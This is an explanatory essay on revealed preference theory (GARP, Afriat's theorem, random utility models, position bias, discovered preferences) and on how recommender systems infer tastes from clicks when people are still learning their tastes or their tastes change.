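# Revealed preference when tastes are learned or change, and what it means for recommender systems

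## How economists and recommender systems read choices

Revealed preference is the inference that a person who chooses A when B was available prefers A to B. Economists have applied it to consumers since the 1930s, usually assuming that each person has one set of preferences that doesn't change while they observe her. Recommender systems, which pick the videos, songs or posts a person sees next, make much the same inference from clicks and plays. This inference is less reliable when a person chooses differently at different times. She may have been learning what she likes, her tastes may have changed, or she may have made a choice she would rather not have made.

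### Preference, utility and choice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "she prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to a particular person or group, and comparative because it ranks one thing against another without grading either on its own.

Utility is a number assigned to each option, written u(A) for option A, such that a person prefers A to B exactly when u(A) > u(B). Only the order of the numbers matters. If somebody prefers pop to jazz and jazz to opera, the numbers 300, 2 and 1 represent her preferences just as well as 3, 2 and 1 do, and the wider gap does not mean that she likes pop more intensely. Such numbers can exist only if she can rank every pair of options and her rankings never form a cycle.

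Economists used to think that people pursue pleasure, and by "utility" they meant the quantity of pleasure an option yields. In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and he urged social scientists to use rankings instead.

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson pressed the objection further. By then the theory of consumer choice rested on indifference, meaning the combinations of goods between which a consumer has no preference. Samuelson argued that if economists cannot know by introspection how utility behaves, as the theorists themselves said, they cannot know how indifference behaves either. Their only ground for the usual assumption about it was that it led to plausible-looking demand. He proposed to "start anew" and define preference by choice, without reference to what goes on in the consumer's head.

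On the simplest definition of this kind, X is at least as good as Y for a person if she has ever chosen X from a set that also contained Y. She strictly prefers X if she has also never chosen Y when X was available. Economists have largely declined to follow Samuelson fully, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, though some still hold that preferences are nothing more than patterns in choice. Economists still use his method to recover a person's ranking from her choices and to test whether any stable ranking could explain them. One such test is GARP, the generalized axiom of revealed preference.

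One objection to equating preference with choice is that choices also depend on beliefs. A person choosing between two sweets may simply like one better, but a person choosing a university course is also guessing where it will lead. Someone with the same desires and a different guess would choose another course.

Much everyday consumption is more like the university course than it seems. Nelson (1974), in *Advertising as Information*, distinguished the qualities of a product that a buyer can inspect before paying, such as the style of a dress, from those she cannot, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna. An experience good is one whose value a person can learn only by consuming it, and songs and films are mostly experience goods. A listener can learn from a label that a track is jazz and lasts six minutes, but not whether she will enjoy it. Her first play therefore shows what she expected,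 while a repeat play also reflects what she learned by listening. Nelson held that consumers' main power over the sellers of experience goods is the decision whether to buy again.

### The recommender loop

A recommender system works in a loop of four steps:

1. It shows a person some items.
2. It logs her implicit feedback, meaning behaviour such as clicks, plays, skips and watch time that the system uses as evidence of taste.
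3. It fits a statistical model that predicts this behaviour from the logs.
4. It ranks the next items by the prediction and shows her those at the top.

The total of such behaviour, which a platform measures and often tries to raise, is engagement. Twitter published its formula for predicted engagement before it became X, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes this as a first for a major social media platform. For each post the system estimates the probability of several kinds of engagement, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results:

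score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like has weight 1 and a reply has weight 10. A post with a 50% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply scores 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. A post with a 40% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply scores 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so it appears higher in the feed. This design is still in use. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that X released the code for its current feed in January 2026. X's overview of the feed describes a neural network that predicts engagement probabilities for each post, which are then weighted and combined.

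Some researchers state the economic premise behind the loop outright. Chen and Kılınç-Karzan (2021), in *Online Convex Optimization Perspective for Learning from Dynamically Revealed Preferences*, take the case of a streaming platform that recommends videos and observes clicks and viewing, and they write that these actions "reflect the user's true preferences". In their model the user has a parameter θ_true that only she knows. In each of T rounds her circumstances vary, she takes the action that maximises her utility given θ_true, and the platform observes the action (exactly, or with some noise) and revises its estimate θ_t. A loss function ℓ_t measures how badly an estimate fits her action in round t. The measure of success is regret:

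R_T = Σ ℓ_t(θ_t) − min_θ Σ ℓ_t(θ)

Regret is the total loss from the platform's running estimates, minus the total loss from the best single estimate it could have picked with hindsight. The true parameter has no time index, so the user's tastes are the same in every round. If her tastes changed halfway through, even the best single estimate would fit badly, and an algorithm could have low regret and still misjudge her.

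The log records that she played a song, perhaps to the end, but not how satisfied she was. Researchers call the satisfaction felt while or after consuming something experienced utility, and often measure it by asking for a rating. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) gives some evidence of the gap. It describes surveys, placed inside a feed of short videos, that asked users how well the video they had just watched matched their interests. Meta's earlier rules of thumb for inferring interest had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that users agreed with fewer than half of the matches the rules identified. The rules also missed more than half of the videos that users did call a match. Meta does not list the rules, so these figures are not error rates for clicks alone, and a match with a user's interests is only a proxy for satisfaction. Bakhshi, Nguyen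 and colleagues, also at Meta, call clicks and likes "noisy, sparse, and insufficient" in *Retentive Relevance* as a guide to whether a recommendation supports a later return to the platform. They also propose surveying users, but about whether they intend to come back, which a platform may care about more than whether they enjoyed themselves.

### One listener, four readings

In January a music app offers a listener pop or jazz, and she plays pop. In June it makes the same offer and she plays jazz.

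Oddly, she counts as indifferent between pop and jazz under the two-part definition of preference. She has chosen each when the other was on offer, so each is at least as good as the other. She may be indifferent, but several other explanations fit the same two plays, and they have different implications for what the app should offer her in July.

Her utility may be stable, with each choice also reflecting things the app doesn't record, such as her mood or the company she was in. Economists call this a random utility model, since the unseen part looks random to an observer. If she picks pop six times in ten and jazz otherwise, the chance of pop in January and jazz in June is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, the same as for the reverse order, so the order of the plays carries no information. The app should then weight her whole history equally and keep recommending both genres, with pop first if the longer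 record favours it.

Her taste may instead have been fixed all along, without her knowing it. Her latent taste is the average satisfaction she would get from a kind of music, whether or not she knows it. It already favoured jazz in January, but she had hardly heard any, and by June she had heard enough to find out. In formal models, she usually revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule. If this explanation is right, the January play reflects her ignorance of jazz, and the app should discount it. In July it should offer jazz and some other music she barely knows, such as folk, because she may now be as wrong about folk as she was about jazz. It doesn't need to retest pop, which she knew well from the start.

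A change in her taste itself would produce the same two plays. In that case, she would have enjoyed pop more in January and jazz more by June, perhaps because a café near her work played jazz all spring and she got into the habit of listening to it. Her January choice was right when she made it but is now out of date. The app should recommend jazz first and rely mainly on her most recent plays. It should also offer pop occasionally to check whether her taste has changed again.

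The last story is that the June play was a lapse. She sings in a covers band and wants to spend her listening time on the pop songs she has to learn. One evening when she was tired, a jazz playlist was at the top of the screen and she let it run. If asked, she would have said she wished she had played the pop songs instead. Philosophers have long discussed cases like this; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an addict who prefers not to prefer smoking. A preference about which preferences to have, or how they may be changed, is called a meta-preference. If the June play was a lapse, the app should offer pop in July even though she last played jazz, but it would probably have to ask her to learn that she wants pop.

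### Four ways to come to prefer something else

Taste learning and taste change both end with the listener preferring jazz, but for different reasons. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey modelled the desirability of a prospect as the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that in January the listener knows a pop song is worth 6 to her. She thinks there is a 30% chance that jazz suits her, in which case a track is worth 10, and a 70% chance that it doesn't, in which case it is worth 2. The desirability of jazz is then 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4, so she plays pop. By June she has heard more jazz and puts the chance that it suits her at 80%. Its desirability is now 8.4, so she plays it. This is taste learning, because her beliefs about her latent taste have changed while the taste itself has stayed the same. In taste change, what jazz gives her changes.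 A track that would have been worth 2 to her in January is worth 10 in June, whatever she believed about it on either date.

The listener can also learn facts about a product. She might discover that a jazz album features a singer she already loves. Similarly, a shopper who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes fluoride prevents cavities may well switch brands if she stops believing it. Like taste learning, these are changes of belief, but the beliefs are about the product rather than the person's own tastes. An app can convey a fact about an album in a line of text, but the listener has to hear the music to learn whether she likes it.

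Satiation is a temporary fall in satisfaction from repeatedly consuming the same kind of thing. A listener who played pop every day in May may pick jazz in June for a rest, in which case the right recommendation is jazz for a week or two and then pop again. Satiation is easy to mistake for a change in taste. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes, among its examples of changed values, a person who grows tired of her favourite mustard and starts to like another brand better. Whether her taste has changed or she has only had too much of the first brand depends on whether she likes it again after a break.

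### Exploration and the bandit problem

A person who doesn't know her own tastes has a reason to explore, which means choosing an option partly to learn about it, even if it doesn't look best. The standard model is the bandit problem, in which a person chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and each time learns only about the option she tries. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler facing several machines with different, unknown odds has to decide how many coins to spend testing them before he settles on one.

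With the January numbers, trying jazz can be worthwhile. Pop is worth a certain 6 and jazz an expected 4.4, so playing one jazz track instead of pop loses her 1.6 on average. Assume for simplicity that one track settles whether jazz suits her. With probability 0.3 it does, and every later song is worth 10 instead of 6; otherwise she goes back to pop and loses nothing further. The trial therefore adds 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 to the expected value of each later song, which outweighs the loss of 1.6 only if at least two songs are still to come. Nelson's shopper handles this kind of problem by trying a fixed number of brands and then staying with the best of them.

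The app also has a bandit problem, because it gets no feedback on songs it never offers. If it had taken the January play as a sign of a settled taste for pop and stopped offering jazz, the June play would not have happened.

Exploration also makes it unreliable to infer preferences from choices. Suppose she does the calculation in January and plays the jazz track as an experiment. An observer who applies revealed preference will conclude that she prefers jazz, although she expects to enjoy it less than pop. If she then dislikes it and goes back to pop, the log will show a switch between genres even though her tastes never changed.

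## The view that choices reveal a stable utility

Much of applied economics sets aside complications like the listener's experiment with jazz and assumes that one stable utility explains all of a person's choices. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) describes maximising such a utility as the standard criterion of rationality in economics.

### Why economists assume it

Economists who assume a stable utility value the assumption because it can be tested, and they needn't believe that tastes never change. If tastes can change freely between purchases, any sequence of purchases can be explained, and a shopper's past purchases don't help predict her future ones. A fixed utility rules out some sequences, and an analyst can look for those using only prices and quantities, without the introspection that Samuelson distrusted.

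The assumption also limits the analyst's authority to judge the chooser's tastes. Someone who spends all her spare money on opera, or on scratch cards, can pass the test as easily as anyone else. As Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) point out in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, the test requires a consistent ranking, whether or not the preferences are reasonable.

Consistency also benefits the chooser. A listener who prefers pop to jazz, jazz to opera and opera to pop is what economists call a money pump. She would pay a little for each swap to a record she prefers, and after three swaps she would have the record she started with and less money.

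### GARP and Afriat's theorem

Suppose an economist has a shopper's receipts. On occasion t, the prices were pᵗ and the shopper bought the bundle xᵗ, which lists the quantity of each good. The cost of a bundle x at prices p is p·x, the sum of each good's price times its quantity.

If another bundle y would have cost no more than the bundle xᵗ she bought (pᵗ·xᵗ ≥ pᵗ·y), she could have bought y instead, so xᵗ is at least as good for her as y. If y would have cost strictly less, the economist infers that she strictly prefers xᵗ, because she could have bought y and used the money left over to buy more of something. GARP requires that these inferences never form a cycle that includes a strict preference. If her purchases show that x¹ is at least as good as x², x² at least as good as x³, and so on down to xᴷ, then no purchase may show that xᴷ is strictly better than x¹.

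The strict inference depends on the shopper always wanting more of something. Without that assumption, the test could not rule out any purchases. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) note in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that a person who is indifferent between all bundles could have bought anything, so a constant utility fits every possible set of receipts.

It is easy to see that a shopper with a stable utility satisfies GARP, since utility can't fall or stay level all along a chain and end up higher than it began. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse. If a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, then some continuous and strictly increasing utility function exists for which every purchase was the best the shopper could afford. The proof shows how to build one. GARP holds exactly when there are numbers uᵗ, and positive numbers λᵗ, such that for every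 pair of purchases s and t

uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ)

Here uᵗ is the utility of the bundle bought on occasion t, and λᵗ is roughly what an extra unit of money was worth to her then. The inequalities are linear, so a computer can quickly search for numbers that satisfy them. Given such numbers, the utility of any bundle x is the smallest value of uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(x − xᵗ) across the occasions.

Take a shopper who has 9 to spend on two goods. At prices (1,2) she buys (5,2), meaning five units of good 1 and two of good 2, and at prices (2,1) she buys (2,5). Each time the other bundle would have cost 12, which she didn't have, so the purchases can't conflict. Setting both u's to 0 and both λ's to 1 turns each inequality into 0 ≤ 3, and the recipe gives

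U(x) = the smaller of x₁ + 2x₂ − 9 and 2x₁ + x₂ − 9

Every bundle she could have afforded on either occasion scores 0 or less, and the ones she bought score exactly 0.

Afriat's theorem shows that a suitable utility exists, but not that the shopper has it in mind or that it is the only one that fits. The function above has a kink, for example, but smooth functions fit the same receipts. It is also concave, which roughly means that each further unit adds less, but no set of receipts could have shown otherwise because, as Dziewulski and colleagues explain, any purchases that fit a non-satiated ranking also fit a concave utility.

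Passing the test also doesn't prove that her tastes stayed the same. This shopper spent five-ninths of her money on good 1 on one occasion and four-ninths on the other. She might have come to like good 1 a little less in between, and the same purchases would still have passed.

### Two purchases that contradict each other

A different buyer faces the same prices. At prices (1,2) she takes (1,4), and at prices (2,1) she takes (4,1). Both times she spends 9:

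- At prices (1,2), the bundle (1,4) costs 1 + 8 = 9, and (4,1) would have cost 4 + 2 = 6.
- At prices (2,1), the bundle (4,1) costs 8 + 1 = 9, and (1,4) would have cost 2 + 4 = 6.

Each time she passed over a bundle that was 3 cheaper, so by the strict inference she prefers (1,4) to (4,1) and also (4,1) to (1,4). Afriat's inequalities likewise require the utility of (4,1) to be at least 3λ¹ below that of (1,4), and the utility of (1,4) to be at least 3λ² below that of (4,1), which is impossible when the λ's are positive.

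GARP gives only a pass or a fail, so Afriat also proposed a measure of how badly a set of purchases fails. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability* (2024) describes it as the most common such measure in applied work. It is the critical cost efficiency index, and the idea is to shrink every budget by the same proportion until the contradictions go away. For a number e between 0 and 1, the analyst counts xᵗ as at least as good as xˢ only if

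e × pᵗ·xᵗ ≥ pᵗ·xˢ

and infers a strict preference only if the left side is strictly larger. The index is the largest e at which GARP holds. For this buyer the condition is 9e ≥ 6 on both occasions, or e ≥ 2/3. At any e above 2/3 she still strictly prefers each bundle to the other. At e = 2/3 exactly, both comparisons become ties, and a person may be indifferent between two bundles without contradicting herself. Her index is therefore 2/3. On one reading she got as much out of her 9 as a consistent shopper could have got out of 6.

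*Revealed Rationality* (2026) warns that the index can miss a violation when the bundle she bought and the alternative cost exactly the same. Suppose that at prices (2,1) she had bought (5,2) for 12, when (1,4) would have cost 6. At prices (1,2), she bought (1,4) for 9, and (5,2) would also have cost exactly 9. Her purchases still violate GARP, but even the smallest cut in her budget removes the comparison at prices (1,2), so her index is 1.

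Now suppose that the buyer had never eaten good 1, a cheese, before her trip at prices (1,2). She thinks there is one chance in eight that it suits her. If it does, her utility is (8/9) ln x₁ + (1/9) ln x₂, and if it doesn't, only good 2 matters and her utility is ln x₂. Averaging over the two possibilities, her expected utility on that trip is

(1/9) ln x₁ + (8/9) ln x₂

A shopper with a utility of this form spends one-ninth of her money on cheese (good 1) and the rest on good 2. With 9 to spend at prices (1,2), she buys one unit of cheese and four units of good 2, the bundle (1,4). She eats the cheese and finds that she likes it, so on the next trip she wants to spend eight-ninths of her money on it. At prices (2,1), the same 9 buys four units of cheese and one unit of good 2, the bundle (4,1).

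This resolves the contradiction, because her tastes were the same on both trips and each time she bought the best bundle she could, given what she knew. Her purchases still violate GARP because it applies only to the bundles and not to her beliefs about them. Choi and colleagues make the general point that if utility depends on something the analyst doesn't observe, and which varies between choices, purchases can violate GARP even though each of them maximised utility.

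A defender of stable utility can fairly reply that the analyst should run the test only within periods when the shopper learned nothing new. But she learned something between her only two purchases, so each period would contain one purchase, and the test needs at least two to find a contradiction.

### How well people pass

Choi and colleagues (American Economic Review, 2014) tested 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 choices online, each time dividing points between two accounts along a budget line. The rate at which points in one account could be traded for points in the other varied at random. At the end, a computer picked one of the 25 rounds and one of the two accounts, with each account equally likely, and paid the person €0.25 for every point they had put in that account in that round.

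The average efficiency index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% to remove a typical person's contradictions. In an earlier laboratory version, 93 students and staff at Berkeley made 50 choices each. Their average was 0.954, and 60 of them scored above 0.95. The cheese buyer's 0.667 would have been low in either group.

In the Dutch sample, older participants scored 5.1 percentage points lower on average than younger ones, and people on low incomes scored 3.3 points lower than people on high incomes. Households had 15 to 19% more wealth when the person managing their finances scored one standard deviation higher, after controls for income, education and other characteristics. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the index measures something that matters outside the experiment.

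However, a high score doesn't always mean sensible choices. A participant who put every point into the same account in every round would score a perfect 1, because she acts as if only that account mattered. But the accounts were equally likely to pay out, so whenever hers was the more expensive one, she could have had more points at the same odds by choosing the other. To catch this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the accounts reversed, and recomputed the index. The average fell to 0.733. The correction is reasonable, but it relies on a judgement about what people ought to want from a lottery, and revealed preference was appealing partly because it avoided such judgements.

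The experiment also gave participants almost nothing to learn. They knew the odds and did not find out which account had paid until the session was over. Choi and colleagues designed it this way to keep beliefs constant, so that any inconsistency would reflect the quality of the decisions. The participants' scores are good evidence that people choose fairly consistently over half an hour or so among options they understand, but much weaker evidence about whether a listener's choices among unfamiliar music will be consistent from January to June.

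Shopping records cover longer periods and show more contradictions. In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) used supermarket scanner records to study the food purchases of 494 households, of which 396, or about 80%, violated GARP at least once. To judge how serious the violations were, they calculated how much money a trader could extract from each household by exploiting its contradictions. In the two-price example, the trader could buy each bundle at the prices at which the buyer had passed it over, for 6 + 6 = 12, and sell both bundles to her for the 9 + 9 = 18 that she actually spent. His profit of 6 would be a third of her spending. For the supermarket households, the figure was typically about 6% of food spending.

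Echenique and colleagues regard violations of this size as small enough to come from errors in the data, so they do not reject the hypothesis that the households were rational. *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2018) shows that a test that ignores such errors can reject utility maximisation too often. Both are good reasons not to read the 80% as the share of households that are irrational. But we would also expect small violations if people were trying new foods and gradually settling on the ones they liked, so the size of a violation doesn't reveal its cause.

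### A test that is hard to fail

Passing a revealed preference test can also be uninformative. If a household's income rises while prices stay the same, it can still afford everything it could before, so its earlier and later choices cannot contradict each other as long as it spends its whole budget each time. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, remark that when data pass, it is hard to know whether to credit the theory or conclude that almost any data would have passed.

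One remedy is to ask how often a person choosing at random would fail. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces this comparison to the economist Gary Becker, who in 1962 described consumers picking points at random along their budget lines. In the two-price example, the budget lines cross at (3,3). The buyer contradicts herself only if she picks a point with fewer than three units of good 1 at prices (1,2) and a point with fewer than three units of good 2 at prices (2,1). Each stretch is a third of its line, so a buyer who picked points at random would contradict herself with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 and pass eight times in nine.

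Beatty and Crawford use a measure of success proposed by the game theorist Reinhard Selten: the share of people who pass the test minus the share of all possible choices that would pass. If every shopper in town passed the two-price test, the theory would score 1 − 8/9 = 1/9. A theory that ruled out nearly all possible choices and still fit everyone's behavior would score close to 1. Beatty and Crawford applied the measure to a large survey of Spanish consumers and concluded that it can radically change how well economic theory appears to perform. The Dutch experiment is much less open to this objection, because its 25 budget lines form 300 pairs, many of which cross, so a random chooser would have had many chances to fail.

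### Random utility and the logit

A streaming app can't apply GARP directly, because its subscribers don't pay by the song and GARP relies on prices to identify strict preferences. Without prices, each play shows only that the listener liked the track at least as much as the others on offer, so a listener indifferent to all music could have produced any listening history. The two-part definition of preference doesn't help much, since a listener who played pop 99 times and jazz once would still count as indifferent between them.

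The random utility model makes use of those frequencies. The utility of option i on a given occasion is vᵢ + εᵢ, where vᵢ is the stable part and εᵢ the part that the observer doesn't see. If the ε's are independent draws from one particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel, the probability that a person picks option i from a set has a simple form known as the logit:

P(i) = exp(vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ)

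The sum runs over every option in the set, including i. If a listener choosing between pop and jazz picks pop six times in ten, v for pop exceeds v for jazz by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In the ordinary theory only the order of utilities matters, but here the size of the gap also matters because it measures how reliably she picks one over the other.

This precision comes from the assumption about the ε's, and it can mislead. Suppose the app adds a second jazz playlist nearly identical to the first. The logit keeps the ratio of pop to each jazz playlist at 1.5 to 1, so the predicted share of pop falls from 60% to 1.5/3.5, or about 43%. A real listener would probably still choose pop about 60% of the time and split her jazz plays between the two playlists.

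Economists can test random utility without assuming the logit. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (2016) develops a test of whether surveys of different households at different prices could all have come from one population of rational consumers, however varied their tastes. Suppose 60% of shoppers in a town buy (1,4) at prices (1,2), and 60% buy (4,1) at prices (2,1). If the same people shopped both times, at least 20% of them must have made both purchases, which nobody with a stable utility would do. If different people shopped each time, no fixed mixture of stable utilities in the town could have produced both percentages. The model therefore rules out some patterns of choice, though fewer than GARP does when the analyst can follow one person. Dynamic versions, in which the unseen part of utility carries over from one choice to the next, need longer records.

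A click model can use the logit almost unchanged. The options are the items on the screen, and a score sᵢ, computed from data about the user and the item, replaces vᵢ. For each screen in the log, the model gives the clicked item a probability equal to its exp(s) divided by the sum of exp(s) for all the items shown. Training adjusts the scores to make the logged clicks as probable as possible. When a user may also scroll past everything, the model can treat scrolling past as another option with its own score, s₀. The chance that she clicks a single item rather than scrolling past it is then 1/(1 + exp(s₀ − sᵢ)). A feed can use such probabilities when it computes a weighted sum of predicted engagement. The formula describes which item a person clicks, but the scores measure her tastes, as utilities are meant to, only if nothing else about the screen affects her choice.

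### Position bias

An item's position affects whether people choose it. Position bias is the tendency of users to click items near the top of a list whatever their merits. Radlinski and Joachims, in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*, observed it on a search engine they had built for academic articles. Users clicked the fifth result for only about 5% of queries, but they clicked the fiftieth result more often than that when the engine moved it to first or second place. Radlinski and Joachims also report a controlled study of Google searches, in which the researchers swapped the top two results for some participants. In the 56 cases, swapped or not, where expert judges thought the lower of the two more relevant, participants clicked the upper one 19 times and the lower one 13 times.

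An older remedy was to treat a click as a preference for that result over the skipped results above it. This accounts for the order in which people read, but every preference it produces favors a lower result over a higher one. A system that learned only from these preferences would tend to reverse its own rankings.

Radlinski and Joachims proposed randomising the order slightly instead. Their method groups neighbouring results into pairs and flips a coin for each pair to decide which result goes on top, so no result moves more than one place. It counts only clicks on the lower result in each pair. If users click result i just below j more often than they click j just below i, then i is probably more relevant, because each was in the worse position when they clicked it. They tried this for about three months on 44,399 queries. As expected, when shown in the lower position, a result from fiftieth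 place was clicked less often than the engine's original top results.

The same device would work for the music app. Suppose the top slot in a logit model adds a bonus b to whatever occupies it. The log-odds of choosing pop over jazz are then the difference in v plus b when pop is on top, and the difference minus b when jazz is on top. Averaging the two cancels b and leaves only the difference in taste. If the listener picks pop 60% of the time when pop is on top and 40% of the time when jazz is on top, the log-odds are +0.41 and −0.41. They average to zero, so she has no preference between the genres. If the app always listed pop first, its data would wrongly suggest that she prefers pop.

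### Reading a ranking from clicks

In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) examined how often clicks identify a better ranking despite position bias. They analysed a study in which 16 undergraduates used Google to answer ten questions each. A third of the students saw Google's top ten results in reverse order, and another third saw the top two swapped. For each question, Shivaswamy and Joachims took the first list of results a student had seen and moved everything the student clicked during the search to the top. They then compared the new list with the original, using rankings that five assessors had made by hand. The new list was better on about 60% of queries and worse on about 10%. On the remaining 30% the two lists were equally good, mostly because the student had clicked only the top result or nothing.

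This is encouraging for defenders of revealed preference, because the clicks helped six times as often as they hurt, even when the results had started out in a bad order. But the sample was small, and the questions were ones where an outsider could judge which pages were useful. The study measured relevance as assessors saw it, and there is no comparable panel to judge whether a particular listener will enjoy a song.

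Shivaswamy and Joachims also show that clicks don't have to identify the best option to be useful. In their model, a system shows a list y, and the user's clicks imply an improved list ȳ. The best possible list is y*. They assume that the improvement recovers at least a fraction α of what the system had missed, apart from an error ξ:

U(ȳ) − U(y) ≥ α [U(y*) − U(y)] − ξ

Their algorithm describes each list by a set of numerical features. After each round it raises the weights on features that are stronger in ȳ than in y and lowers the weights on those that are weaker. Without errors, the average utility lost per round is at most a constant divided by α√T, where T is the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds halve the bound. Persistent errors can leave a loss that more data won't remove. Like Chen and Kılınç-Karzan's model, the proof requires a fixed utility, because it adds up improvements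 measured by that utility. If she is learning what she likes along the way, a change that was an improvement in an early round may not be one by her later tastes.

Wei and Liu (2026) go further in *IncVNM* and infer a user's order of preference from the order of her clicks. Their system is designed for products with uncertain outcomes, such as shares and insurance. They assume that a user clicks the product she likes best, returns to the list, clicks her next favourite, and stops when nothing else interests her. Each product she clicks therefore ranks above the next one she clicks, and the last ranks above everything she didn't click. If she clicks three products out of eight, the system records two comparisons among the clicked products and five between the third and the rest.

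The system uses these comparisons to estimate a utility for money outcomes, which describes how the user feels about risk. After each screen, it changes the estimate as little as it can while fitting the new comparisons, and it tolerates some violations in case the user clicked by mistake. A stable utility is useful here because it concerns outcomes rather than particular products, so the system can use the estimate to rank a share the user has never seen, or one whose recent returns have changed.

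Wei and Liu tested the system on 463 American shares over 580 screens of eight shares each. At the end, the shares in its top eight were on average less than one place from their correct ranks. When the researchers corrupted half of the click sequences with random swaps, insertions and deletions, the average error rose to a little over two places. Ranking the shares by a standard formula that trades off mean return against variance gave an average error of nearly 15 places.

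But Wei and Liu simulated the user in this test, giving it a fixed utility and having it click the shares that scored above the median on that utility. The results therefore show that the method can recover a stable utility when the clicks come from one, but they can't show that people click in order of preference. The random errors don't imitate position bias either. The system tends to list the shares it rates highest near the top, so a user who clicked the first few in order would appear to confirm its ranking. The system would also record that she preferred the last share she clicked to every share further down, including any she never looked at.

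## The view that tastes are fixed but must be learned by experience

The cheese buyer's tastes were the same on both shopping trips, but she violated GARP because she didn't yet know on the first trip that she liked cheese. Some economists think this kind of ignorance explains much of the inconsistency in people's choices. They assume that preferences are stable, without assuming that people know their own.

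### Plott's discovered preference hypothesis

The economist Charles Plott named this position the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). The hypothesis is that people have stable preferences, which their choices reflect only after practice and feedback. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, quotes Plott's description of rationality as a "process of discovery". On Plott's account, people are prone to various biases when a task is unfamiliar, but with enough incentive and experience they make "considered choices", which reflect preferences they already had.

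To learn their tastes, people need to experience the results of their choices as well as practice choosing. Someone could order from a menu a hundred times and learn nothing about her tastes if the food never came. She also needs a reason to care about the result, so experimenters who hold this view pay their subjects according to what they choose.

If Plott is right, economists should discount people's early choices and rely on later ones. A diner's first order at an Ethiopian restaurant is a guess based on the menu, and her second may be an experiment. After a year of weekly visits, her usual order is much better evidence of what she likes. When psychologists find that people contradict themselves in one-off laboratory tasks, economists who accept the hypothesis can reply that those people hadn't had time to learn.

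Practice can improve people's choices by teaching them about their circumstances or about their own tastes, a distinction Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2018) draw in *Preference Discovery*. For example, a bidder may change her bids over several auctions because she has worked out the rules, without learning anything about how much she wants the object.

### How experience corrects a belief

Suppose a listener could score every track by how much she enjoyed it. Tracks within a genre differ, so her scores vary around an average, which is her latent taste for that genre. Call the variance of the scores h. She doesn't know the average, but she has a belief about it, which is a bell curve with some mean and a variance k. The less she knows about the genre, the larger k is. After she hears one track, Bayes' rule gives

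new belief = (1 − r) × old belief + r × latest experience, where r = k/(k + h)

The weight r is close to 1 when she knows little about the genre and its tracks are similar, because she learns a lot from one track. It is close to 0 when she knows the genre well or when its tracks vary widely. Each track reduces her uncertainty from k to (1 − r)k, so later tracks change her belief less than early ones.

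Suppose she expects her enjoyment of the genre to be 5 before hearing any of it, and k and h are both 4. The first track gets a weight of 4/8, or one half. Her uncertainty then falls to 2, so the second track gets 2/6, or a third, and the third track gets a quarter. After each track, her belief is the plain average of her starting guess and the scores so far.

Now suppose her true average for the genre is 6, and the only alternative is a genre she knows well, which is worth 4 to her. She never explores, so she always plays whichever genre she currently believes is better. She starts with the new genre because she expects it to be worth 5. If the first track scores 8, her belief rises to 6.5. If it scores 2, her belief falls to 3.5, and she goes back to the old genre.

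If she gives the first track a score of 3, her belief falls to exactly 4, and any lower score makes her drop the genre. Her scores are normally distributed with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, so 3 is one and a half standard deviations below the mean, and there is a 6.7% chance that she scores the track below 3 and drops a genre she would have enjoyed. She then hears no more of it, so her belief stays below 4 and she never discovers her mistake. Each song she plays from then on gives her 2 points less, on average, than the dropped genre would have given. There is a further 1.9% chance that she continues after the first track but gives up after the second.

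An observer would see her play the new genre once and then only the old one. He wouldn't notice anything wrong, and would conclude that she had tried the new genre and preferred the old one. She would say the same if he asked her.

The opposite mistake, overrating a genre, doesn't last. If her true average for the new genre were 2, she would still start by playing it, but after a few bad tracks her belief would fall below 4 and she would stop. If she underrates a genre, though, she can miss out on it for as long as she listens to music.

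A little exploration would help. The first track scored 2 and left her belief at 3.5. If she then heard a track of average quality for her, a 6, her belief would rise to 4.33 and she would come back.

### Experiments that look like reversals

A learner who does explore poses a different problem for the observer, because she sometimes chooses what she expects to enjoy less. In *Preference discovery and experimentation*, Cooke (2017) works out what her choices can still reveal. In his example, a commuter called Alice knows how much she likes the bus. Uber has just arrived in her city, and she has never used it but expects to like it less than the bus.

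One morning Alice takes the bus to work, believing that she will start a new job the next day and walk there. During the day she learns that she will stay in her old job for a few more weeks, and she takes an Uber home. Her tastes and her beliefs about Uber were the same on both rides. The only change was that finding out whether she likes Uber became more useful, because she now had weeks of commuting ahead. The usual inference would be that she preferred the bus in the morning and Uber in the evening.

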